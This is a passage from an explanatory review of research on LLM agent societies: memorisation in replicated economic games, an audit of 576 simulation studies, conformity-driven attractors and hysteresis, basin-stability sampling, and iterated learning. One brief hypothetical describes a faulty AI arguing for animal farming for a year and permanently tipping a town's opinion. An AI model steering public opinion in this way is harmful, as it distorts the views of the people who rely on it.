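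The two strategies differ only for offers between 30 and 40 points, and most models never made such offers to each other. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same set of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, used the profitable cut-off. It refused offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it used the human cut-off even though this lost it points. Two other models moved their cut-off part of the way towards the profitable one, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no clear cut-off. One of these three, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing.

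Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of memorisation. Most of the other models neither followed the new payoffs properly nor reproduced the human result, a possibility that gets little attention in the dispute over the naming game. An average refusal rate would hide the difference between a model that has memorised the experiment and one that barely responds to the offers. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict any of their behaviour.

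Qwen3-32B showed another sign of memorization in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game is repeated, people often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds.

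### Agreement that looked instant

SILICA's naming game had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. Six of the models agreed on a name by the 50th encounter, the earliest the program could detect agreement. In the five with surviving detailed records, the agents all chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 encounters. They hadn't needed to negotiate, so Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were retrieving an answer.

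However, the program had shown every agent the names in the same order. When it couldn't read a reply, it recorded the first name in the list. The agents might therefore have been agreeing on a position instead of a name. To test this, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with random names. If every agent had been choosing the same favourite name, this would have changed nothing. If the agents had only been choosing by position, they would no longer have started out favouring the same name and could have settled on any of them.

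The result fell between the two. After shuffling, the five models needed 75 to 129 encounters to agree, but they settled on the same name as before. A shared preference for that name speeds up agreement, but some agents begin with other names and have to adjust to their partners. Among the other models, Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill agreed as quickly as before, but on E instead of A.

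Even with shuffled lists, every model whose agents reached agreement did so faster than simple rule-based agents, which took a median of 2,076 encounters. The fastest model was 28 times as fast as the rule-based agents, and the slowest was about twice as fast. The agents do negotiate in this game, but they have much less to settle because they already share preferences.

The flaw in the original design doesn't affect Ashery and colleagues' experiments, because they shuffled the letters for every agent at every encounter. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert checked for a related problem, strong preferences among their ten letters, before the agents interacted, but this check misses any bias that appears only after a mismatch.

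A shared preference in the simulated town could also mislead a researcher. Suppose almost every agent's favourite compromise is to keep farms but ban cages. The residents might agree on it after a few conversations, and the researcher could attribute the agreement to persuasion. A real town whose residents started with many different compromises in mind might take years to agree, or never agree.

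### Right in round one, wrong in round ten

A value-equilibrium test depends on how a group changes over time, and SILICA's public-goods game is a simple way to test such change. Four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every member 0.4 points. Contributing a point therefore earns the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. Human players typically start by contributing about half their points and end at about 15%.

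Eight of the eleven models with complete results contributed within 10 percentage points of what people did in round one, but none did in the last round. By then, seven models contributed more than they had at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple rule-based agent that contributes when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

The match in round one is not very impressive, since half is an obvious first guess for anyone dividing 20 points. The failure to follow the human trend matters more. Bin Tareaf also let agents spend points to punish others. This option raised contributions in a well-known human experiment, but it lowered the models' final contributions in four of the nine cases that could be compared. A simulated town with accurate starting opinions could likewise move in the opposite direction from a real one.

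Small changes in presentation could also alter the results. When the prompt listed the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of its naming games when its persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was written as a table. However, only 8 of 71 comparisons between different presentations of the same information showed a significant shift. Changes to the instructions or other content mattered more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, for instance, lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

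Bin Tareaf grades findings by how much they can support:

| Grade | What a finding has to do |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Appear in the basic version of the experiment with at least one model |
| Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions, in at least three families of models, and not reverse under the changed payoffs |
| Transferable | Also match the human figures, with transcripts that fit the process observed in people |

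No finding was transferable. The formation of conventions was robust, and everything else was exploratory. But the requirement about payoffs doesn't suit the naming game well. In the changed version, agents earned points by choosing different names, so they should have stopped agreeing if they were following the payoffs. Bin Tareaf treats the lack of a reversal as support for the finding, but it could equally mean that the agents were ignoring the payoffs.

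The grades are also one researcher's scheme, and the plan that Bin Tareaf published before the first run didn't include them. Most of the human data come from students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that doesn't match these figures might still resemble people elsewhere.

Larger models may match human behavior better, but the evidence is mixed. In the number-choosing game, the larger the Qwen3 model, the closer its choices were to people's, across all four sizes. But in the first round of the public-goods game, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 50%, as people did, while the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 15%.

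### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles (2026)* examines whether weaknesses like these are common across the field. The September 2026 version assesses 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 93% |
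| Memory | Agents carry their experience from one round to the next | 84% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not steer agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36% |

Only 14 studies met all six. The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough detail to judge, so the true figures are probably lower.

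To test unawareness, the researchers gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They were right about 70% of the time for studies of opinions and the spread of information, which are the closest to a value-equilibrium test. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models had recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The researchers think the increase suggests that the problem grows as models improve, although the two reviews covered different papers.

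These figures measure what models can infer when asked. Bose's and Bin Tareaf's results suggest that recognition often has little effect on behaviour, so a recognition rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the results are recall. But at that rate, most studies can't rule out recall by assuming that the model can't tell what they are about.

The same six models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. This figure is rough. Gemini 3.7 Flash objected to 27% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Terra to 72%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' average agreement with human judges was moderate (0.49, where 0 is chance). The models often objected to personality descriptions that the human judges considered a normal part of building a varied population.

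### Three agents and a theory of friendship

The researchers also repeated five published experiments after redesigning them to meet the criteria. One, by Cisneros-Velarde (2024), tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance. According to this theory and a later extension, a group of three people is balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. Someone with two friends who hate each other is in an unbalanced group and feels pressure to take sides.

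In the original experiment, the program told the agents who liked whom, then asked each one whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. All six recent models recognised what the experiment was testing. During the repeated runs, agents frequently cited Heider's theory when explaining their decisions.

In the redesigned version, each agent had a name, a personality and a memory. An agent could no longer see how the other two felt about each other and had to work this out from group conversations. The agents also described their attitudes in their own words, and a program classified each description as positive or negative by its tone.

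Three agents hold six one-way attitudes, and each attitude can start positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 starting points. The researchers ran each starting point ten times with Llama 3 70B. In the original design, 60.7% of the 640 runs ended in balance, compared with 34.4% in the redesigned version. An agent with two friends who were enemies of each other would often remark on the awkwardness but stay friends with both.

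The researchers conclude that the models had been acting out the theory because they recognised it. Their evidence comes from introducing their changes in stages. Requiring conversation made almost no difference on its own, and adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points. Adding the changes meant to keep agents unaware of the theory brought the total drop to 26 points.

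But those last changes, besides hiding the theory, also altered what the agents knew and how their responses were scored. An agent that doesn't know two others are enemies has no reason to take sides, even if it would if it knew. Scoring free text by its tone could also give different results from a forced choice between positive and negative. The experiment shows that the original result depended on how the original test was designed, but recognition may explain only part of the drop.

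In an experiment on fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. After the researchers deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56% to 33%. In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster once the prompt no longer told agents to pass them on as accurately as possible. Both changes removed an instruction, so the results are evidence of steering but provide little evidence about contamination.

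In an experiment on following the crowd, the effect was weaker when agents learned their peers' opinions through conversation instead of reading a count. In the last experiment, on how social networks grow, a few agents had far more connections than the rest in both designs. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes the original effects as often vanishing or reversing, but its figures more often show them shrinking.

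The audit suggests using models trained only on historical texts, though it offers no way to remove a model's knowledge of an experiment. One such model, Talkie-13B, has a cut-off of 1930, so its training data can't include Asch's experiments, Heider's balance theory or the naming game. This comes close to the control over training data that Barrie and Törnberg say is missing. A researcher could use such a model to check whether a familiar result appears without knowledge of the literature. It would be a poor choice for playing the town's residents, though, because its training data wouldn't cover modern factory farming and its arguments would reflect the values of its own period.

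## Can reruns from different starting opinions map where a simulated society settles?

Reruns can map where a simulated society settles if the society is simple enough. When every agent holds one of two opinions and sees how many others hold each, a single number describes the starting point, and a few hundred runs cover the whole range. A more realistic society has far more possible starting points than anyone could test, so a researcher has to sample them and may miss an end state.

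### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, reran simple societies of this kind with nine language models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social, such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and six of them trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The list includes "animal use for industry" and "meat consumption immoral", which would suit the town.

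A typical population had 50 agents, all played by the same model without personas. The program picked an agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49, and asked it to choose an opinion to support. Then it picked another agent and did the same. Agents had no memory and couldn't see their own previous answer. The program renamed the agents and shuffled the list before every question to keep names and positions from influencing the results. Unlike players in the naming game, the agents earned nothing by agreeing.

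De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a population by its balance of opinion. If the two opinions are A and B, then:

*m = (agents supporting A − agents supporting B) / all agents*

The balance is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the population is evenly split, and −1 when everyone supports B. With 15 agents for A and 35 for B, it is −0.4.

In the most detailed cases, the researchers ran the population 25 times from each of seven starting balances. One of these cases used Google's Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Populations that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When only 10% of agents started with self-identification, almost every run ended in agreement on biological sex classification. At some balances between these two, runs from the same start went both ways. The paper gives two figures for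 where this mixed range begins, 30% support for self-identification in one passage and about 20% in another.

This society has two attractors, and which one it reaches depends on its history. The same model had only one attractor when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. Its populations ended up supporting renewable energy even when almost everyone started out supporting fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B had only one attractor for the gender question, so the number of attractors depends on the model as well as the question.

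De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for cases where a population settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. As in the group-size study, the term does not refer to human values.

### Conformity and bias

To explain these results, the researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on the balance of opinion it sees. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the chance of choosing A followed the same curve:

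*P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P(m)* rises from 0 to 1 as A becomes more popular.

The number *β* measures conformity. An agent with a *β* of 0 chooses at random, regardless of what the others think, while one with a very high *β* nearly always joins the majority unless the majority is small and the agent's bias points the other way. The bias, *h*, has the same units as *m*, so an agent with an *h* of 0.1 facing an even split behaves as an unbiased agent would if A led by 55% to 45%.

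Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field. So De Marzo and colleagues could use existing results about when a magnet can stay pointing against the field.

The equation also shows where a population can settle. The share of agents supporting A is *½(1 + m)*. Each step replaces one agent's opinion with a new choice, which is A with probability *P(m)*. If that probability is higher than A's current share, support for A tends to grow, and if it is lower, support tends to shrink. At an equilibrium the two are equal:

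*½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1} = ½(1 + m)*

which simplifies to:

*m = tanh[β(m + h)]*

Suppose the town's residents behave like these agents, with a *β* of 2, and A is the view that animal farming should end. The table shows the chance that the next resident chooses A, for a weak and a stronger bias towards A.

| Residents who now want farming to end | Chance that the next one does, if *h* = 0.1 | Chance that the next one does, if *h* = 0.3 |
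|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

With the weak bias, support for ending farming shrinks if it starts at 10% or 30% and grows if it starts at 50%. Solving the equilibrium condition gives two stable states, at *m* ≈ 0.97 and *m* ≈ −0.93, where about 99% and 3% of residents, respectively, want farming to end. The tipping point between them is at *m* ≈ −0.20, or 40% support. The hypothetical town starts at this tipping point, so chance would decide which stable state it reaches.

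With the stronger bias, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share in every row. Support therefore grows from any start, and only the positive state remains, at *m* ≈ 0.99. But growth can be very slow. When 15% of residents support A, the next resident to choose picks A only 17% of the time. A researcher who stopped the run there could easily mistake slow growth for a second stable state.

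### The boundary between one end state and two

The two stable states and the tipping point are where the S-shaped curve *tanh[β(m + h)]* crosses the straight line *m*. As *h* increases, the curve slides to the left, and the tipping point and the negative state move towards each other until they meet and disappear.

At the moment when they meet, the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is *β{1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]}*, which equals *β(1 − m²)* at an equilibrium. Setting this to 1 gives *m = −√(1 − 1/β)*. Putting that value back into the equilibrium condition gives the largest bias that still allows two stable states:

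*h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)*

For a *β* of 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, which lies between the two biases in the table. The same limit applies to a bias towards B. If *β* is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once and there is one equilibrium whatever the bias.

A researcher can question single agents at different balances of opinion, fit *β* and *h*, and calculate the end states without running the society. De Marzo and colleagues checked such predictions on 20 random pairs of opinions for each model. For each pair, they started ten runs with 95% of agents holding the opinion that the model was biased against. The calculated boundary separated the pairs in which agents stayed with that opinion from those in which they returned to the one the model favored.

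By this calculation, more than 60% of the pairs have two end states with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

However, the map depends on how the prompt is worded. The researchers tried five introductions, which presented the list of opinions as the views of fellow AI assistants, as survey results, or in other ways. The S-shape appeared with all five, but *β* and *h* changed enough that some questions could have two end states under one wording and only a single end state under another. That difference doesn't correspond to anything in a real society. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 had little effect.

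Larger populations were, if anything, more likely to have two end states. Between 20 and 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink, perhaps because a longer list of other agents' opinions dominates the prompt. Flint and colleagues found that large groups always reach the same end state from the same starting opinions. The two results are compatible, because a large group may reach a second end state only from different starting opinions.

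### When temporary pressure has permanent effects

A society with two stable states can show hysteresis, meaning its present state depends on past pressures as well as current ones. A bent ruler, for example, snaps to the other side when pushed hard enough and stays there when the pushing stops.

De Marzo and colleagues produced this effect by adding agents that never changed their opinion and later removing them. On the gender question, the population switched opinion and kept the new one after the removal. On the energy question, it returned to its previous opinion, even though the added group was much larger. The remaining agents did not remember the added agents' influence, but each one saw the opinions it had produced.

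The researchers also raised and lowered the pressure in small steps, starting each step from the final state of the previous one. On the gender question, within a range of pressures, the population held one opinion as the pressure rose and the other as it fell. Such a sweep can reveal a second attractor in fewer runs than a search through random starts, but only if that kind of pressure leads to it.

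With hysteresis, a temporary fault could have a lasting effect on the town's opinion. Suppose a fault makes the residents' AI argue for animal farming for a year, and the company then repairs it. If the town has one attractor, opinion gradually recovers. If it has two, opinion may have crossed the tipping point, in which case repairing the AI will not bring it back. The company's next survey would then show a settled majority for farming, and the next AI would learn from that survey.

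### Agents that cannot argue

The equation fits so well partly because the experiment leaves out most of what people do when they disagree. The agents are identical, so none of them represents a farmer or an activist. They can't see their own last answer, so none can stick to a view unless the researcher forces it to. They see only each other's labels, so an agent that "supports" ending animal farming can't describe a slaughterhouse to the others, and a majority can persuade them only by its size. No end state could track the truth under these conditions.

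Residents with only two options also cannot compromise. If they could choose to keep farms but ban cages, they might settle on that option from starting opinions that would otherwise lead to opposite extremes.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these restrictions. It gave 32 agents different personas and connected them by friendly and unfriendly ties. In each of eight rounds, each agent sent its connections a short message with its position and one reason for it. The questions were political statements and mathematics problems with two possible answers. Four models played the agents in 9,600 groups.

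A related equation still predicted the agents' behaviour fairly well. It gives each agent its own bias and lets friendly and unfriendly connections have different effects. It scored 75% to 86% at predicting the agents' next opinions, on a measure where copying their current opinions scores 50%. It scored 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. The equation doesn't use the content of the messages, so the number of connections on each side seems to account for much of the influence. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it sorted messages into those from sources the agent "tends to agree with" and those from sources it doesn't.

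But the agents responded to more than the number of neighbours who held each answer. On the mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbours more than agents with the wrong one. For all four models, groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. Something in the messages, or in the agents' own understanding of the problem, favoured the correct answer. Moral questions have no answer key, so a researcher could not check for the same tendency in the town's debate about farming.

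### How many starting points are enough?

Seven starting balances were enough for De Marzo and colleagues because all the possible starts lay along one line, so at least one of the evenly spaced starts would fall in any basin wider than the gap between them. Covering the possible starts this way takes far more runs when they vary along more dimensions. For a survey with ten questions, testing seven levels of support for each would mean running about 282 million combinations.

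Two simulated towns could match on every average in a survey and still be different starting points, because averages leave out who knows whom. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated students who talked to one another and to an AI. It compared two classrooms with the same set of values for how close students were to their classmates, but assigned those values to different classmates. The class averages were identical for two days and then diverged.

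The alternative is to sample starts at random. Scientists who study physical systems measure the size of an attractor's basin by the share of random starts that reach the attractor. They call this share basin stability, and they use large samples to estimate it. *Multistability in the Duffing--Holmes oscillator* (2026) used 4,096 starts for each setting of an oscillator with a three-number state, which kept the error to about one percentage point. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping points, needed several billion runs because it also varied uncertain features of the model.

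Finding out whether an attractor exists takes fewer runs than measuring its basin. If a basin holds a share *p* of the starts, the chance that *n* random starts all miss it is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share of starts in the basin | Chance that 25 random starts miss it | Starts needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

If 5% of the possible starts lie in a second basin, a researcher who runs the town from 25 random starts has a 28% chance of missing that basin and getting the same result every time.

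These figures assume that every start leads to one end state. Near a tipping point, the same start can lead to different end states, so the researcher also has to repeat runs from the same start. Twenty-five runs from one start show how much randomness affects the outcome there, but they count as only one starting point on the map. Even if all 25 end in the same state, the probability that the next run will end elsewhere could still be as high as about 11%.

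The share of starts in a basin also depends on which starts the researcher samples. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) distinguishes between sampling every possible start and sampling only those that could occur in practice. In the town, a random draw from all possible opinions would include many populations that have never existed, such as one where every churchgoer opposes farming and nobody else does. A basin that covers half of such draws may be irrelevant, and the town as it is today may lie in one that covers only 1%. A researcher who wants to learn about a real place would do better to sample around real surveys, past and present.

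Sampling works only if the researcher can tell where each run has ended, and the slow climb in the earlier example makes that difficult. Some systems also have basins so finely interwoven that a tiny change in the starting point leads to a different attractor. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) examines how well random sampling works on such systems. Nobody knows whether societies of language models have basins like that.

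### The same world, ten times

A researcher needs to know how much outcomes vary from the same start before attributing a different outcome to a different start. For example, an earlier version of the classroom study compared seven conditions, most of them different chatbot styles, with one long run of each. The recorded data later showed that five of the runs had started from a different classroom. With only one run per condition, nobody could separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the classroom, and the researchers had to rerun all seven from the same start.

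Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured this kind of variation. They built a world of 50 agents with different personas, running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and gave them no task. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats, and they wrote their own memories. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same start, so the runs differed only through random word choice and its effects on the timing of events.

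In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. Two agents counted as a lasting pair if they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. On average, a world had about 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225.

To test whether the same pairs formed repeatedly, Alisch and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance. Their simpler baseline assumes that all pairs are equally likely, but two very sociable agents will often pair up even if neither particularly likes the other. The stricter baseline therefore keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each world and shuffles who those partners are.

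| Worlds in which a pair formed | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected from sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs formed in four or more worlds. That is almost seven times as many as the simpler baseline predicts, but only about twice as many as the stricter one does. The excess over the stricter baseline is unlikely to be luck, since fewer than 1 in 400 shuffles produced as many pairs. But it depends somewhat on definitions, and disappears if a pair counts as lasting after four hours of contact.

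Most friendships still depended on chance. Of the 544 pairs that formed at least once, 370 formed in only one world. Agents with similar personalities were barely more likely to become friends. Friendships were more likely to last if both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met, but knowing this barely improved a prediction based on how much they talked in those first hours. If the town's residents behaved this way, the mood of one early conversation could determine whom a dairy farmer listened to for years.

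Overall patterns were more repeatable than individual ties. Of 37 measures, including how quickly pairs fell silent and how clustered the network was, 32 met the researchers' standard for stability. The standard is lenient, since a measure passes if its standard deviation across worlds is less than 71% of its average. Most did much better, with a median of 17% among those the paper plots. The failing measures mainly tracked whether similar agents connect, and their averages were close to zero, which makes the standard hard to meet.

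The repeated pairs did not appear with another model. In ten worlds run on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed in four or more of them, although the stricter baseline predicted about two such pairs. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess of repeated pairs, but with only five worlds each, the test would probably have missed an effect of the original size.

Alisch and colleagues studied who talks to whom, and did not test where opinions settle. Every run also began from the same start, so their design can't map basins. Their study does help a researcher decide what to compare between reruns. If the town behaves like their simulated world, the final level of support for farming might be fairly similar across reruns even when different residents support it. Experiments with parallel human groups would be needed to test whether groups of people are repeatable in the same respects.

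The ten worlds ran for about 700 hours in total on 32 high-end graphics processors. At that rate, one run from each of 59 starting points would take more than 4,000 hours.

### Has anyone rerun a surveyed society on moral values?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have built a simulated society from survey data, deliberately varied its starting moral opinions, and rerun it to see where it settles. Several studies have done part of this.

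| Study | Agents based on survey respondents | Moral questions | Starting opinions varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | No | Some | Yes |
| El and colleagues | Yes | Some | No |
| *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* | Yes | Yes | No |

El and colleagues came closest on political questions. Their personas described real people who had answered a long American survey, and the statements included "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". They ran each group four times with the same personas, connections and question. The repeats often differed in whether a majority formed, held or switched sides. But each agent based its opening opinion on its persona, so the researchers never tested what would happen if the same personas started with different views.

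*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) started from real opinions, though on transport policy. The study turned 514 German survey respondents into agents played by GPT-4o mini. Each agent began with its respondent's answer, from 1 to 6, on whether they would vote for a party that wanted to phase out new petrol and diesel cars. The simulation ran for 16 rounds, each representing three months. In every round, the agents saw the current results for their state and the country and answered again. The new answers became the next round's results, much as the town's survey feeds back through its AI.

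Support rose strongly, and many agents that had started in the middle of the scale ended at 6. Another agent played a low-income 65-year-old woman who distrusted the government's climate policies. It began at 2, rose to 4 and fell back to 3 in the last round, when it mentioned that 73.1% of people in its state were in favour. The wording of the prompts affected how far opinion moved. With neutral descriptions in German, most of the middle group reached 6, while in English the answers ranged from 4 to 6.

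The rise could mean that this society has an attractor at full support, that its real starting opinions happened to lie in one of several basins, or that GPT-4o mini favours climate policy whatever the other agents say. Torkayesh and colleagues used only one set of starting opinions, so their results can't separate these explanations. Rerunning the same 514 agents with their starting answers reversed would show whether support still rises when most of them begin opposed. Running them without the poll results would show how much of the rise comes from the agents' influence on one another.

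## Do the end points belong to the society or to the model?

When every rerun of a simulated town settles on the same values, the residents may have persuaded one another, or the model prior may have led them to those values. If the prior is responsible, many other towns simulated with the same model would settle on those values too.

### Learners who teach learners

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses a theorem about how languages change to show how a population can end up with its members' prior, the probability they give each belief before hearing anything, without anyone reasoning badly. In the chains it studies, each learner hears only the previous learner. The learner updates its prior by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for taking evidence into account, to get its posterior. It then adopts one belief at random according to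 the posterior and teaches it to the next learner. A belief with a posterior of 20% therefore has a 20% chance of adoption.

Suppose the question is whether caged hens suffer. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 that the hens don't suffer and 0.3 that they do. Each learner hears one remark from its teacher, and the remark matches the teacher's belief 90% of the time.

The first teacher believes that hens suffer. If the learner hears a remark to that effect, its probability for the favoured belief, that they don't suffer, falls from 0.7 to

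*(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.206*

If the teacher misspeaks and the learner hears the opposite remark, the probability rises to 0.955. The chance that the learner adopts the favoured belief is therefore 0.9 × 0.206 + 0.1 × 0.955, or about 0.28. Repeating the calculation gives the figures for later generations.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the favoured belief if the first teacher rejects it | 0 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
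| Chance of the favoured belief if the first teacher holds it | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Both chains approach the prior of 0.7, and the remaining distance shrinks by about 40% in each generation. The first teacher's belief is one piece of evidence that later learners receive only at second or third hand, while every learner starts with the prior.

The chain stays at the prior once it gets there. If 70% of teachers hold the favoured belief, learners hear remarks for it 66% of the time and against it 34% of the time, which is exactly what the prior leads them to expect. On average, they then adopt the favoured belief with probability 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.7. In general, for any belief *h* and any evidence *d*:

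*Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)*

where the sum runs over everything a learner might hear.

Clearer remarks slow the chain down but don't change where it ends. If remarks match the teacher's belief 99% of the time, the first chain has reached only 0.27 by generation ten.

The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior, to learn in the same way, and to know how reliable remarks are. It must also be possible to get from any belief to any other. If remarks were always accurate and the two beliefs never led to the same remark, every learner would copy its teacher and the first belief would last forever. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the result extends beyond a single line of learners. In a very large population where each newcomer learns from one random member, the share holding each belief also converges to the prior.

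The result changes if learners always adopt the likeliest belief. In the example, a single remark outweighs the prior, so each learner believes whatever it hears. Remarks are wrong equally often in both directions, so the chain ends at 50% for each belief and the bias disappears. If remarks were less than 70% accurate, the prior would outweigh them and every learner would adopt the favoured belief, turning a moderate bias into unanimity.

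The learners also have no evidence about hens except what other learners tell them. Suppose that caged hens do suffer, and that each learner spends a day watching some, which gives the right impression 90% of the time. The share holding the false belief that the prior favours then settles at about 32% instead of 70%, so the end point depends on both the prior and what the learners observe.

A simulated society meets one of the theorem's conditions better than a real one, because a single model often plays every resident. It is less clear that the agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which language models departed from the rule when evidence conflicted. Agents that see what everyone else thinks can also have two end states, as in the conformity equation, but the theorem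 allows only one. The theorem therefore describes what can happen in a simulated society, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### The telephone game

In the game of telephone, a message changes as players whisper it down a line. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had language models play it with 20 texts written by people. Each agent had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it, then pass the result to the next agent. The researchers ran five 50-step chains for every combination of text, task and model, or 1,800 chains in all, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was.

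To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

*final = I + s × initial*

If *s* is 0, the first text has no effect on the last. If *s* is 1, the last texts differ from each other as much as the first texts did. Perez and colleagues therefore use 1 − *s* as the strength of the attractor. Its position is *I*/(1 − *s*), the value that the line leaves unchanged.

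A researcher could do the same with reruns of the town. If towns that start with 10%, 40% and 90% opposed to farming end at 50%, 53% and 58%, the line has *I* = 0.49 and *s* = 0.1. The attractor is at 0.49/0.9, or about 54%, and its strength is 0.9.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but the attractors varied in strength. They were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the model's own tendencies mattered more when the instructions left it more freedom. Simulated residents usually have a lot of freedom. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral.

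The positions of the end points differed between models too. The same 20 texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. Results after one step were also a poor guide to results after fifty. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine steps.

Fitting a straight line can miss a second attractor. Suppose the town has attractors at 30% and 60%, and runs starting at 10% and 40% end at 30% while runs starting at 60% and 90% end at 60%. The fitted line puts a single attractor at 41%, where no run ended. This may have happened in the study, since the positivity of the Llama models' texts fell into two clusters. A researcher should check where each run ended before relying on the line.

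Perez and colleagues avoid calling these attractors "priors" because they don't want to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. Their method only requires that the text keeps moving towards the same values, so it can locate an attractor but doesn't explain what causes it.

### Models trained on their own output

In the town's feedback loop, the company also retrains its AI on opinions that the previous AI has influenced. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality in models that learn from their own output. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treated it as a chain of learners. They trained Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and continued for ten generations. Using a fresh copy each time gave every learner the same prior.

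They began some chains with ordinary text and others with artificial text whose grammar had no exceptions. Among other things, they measured how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs with different random numbers.

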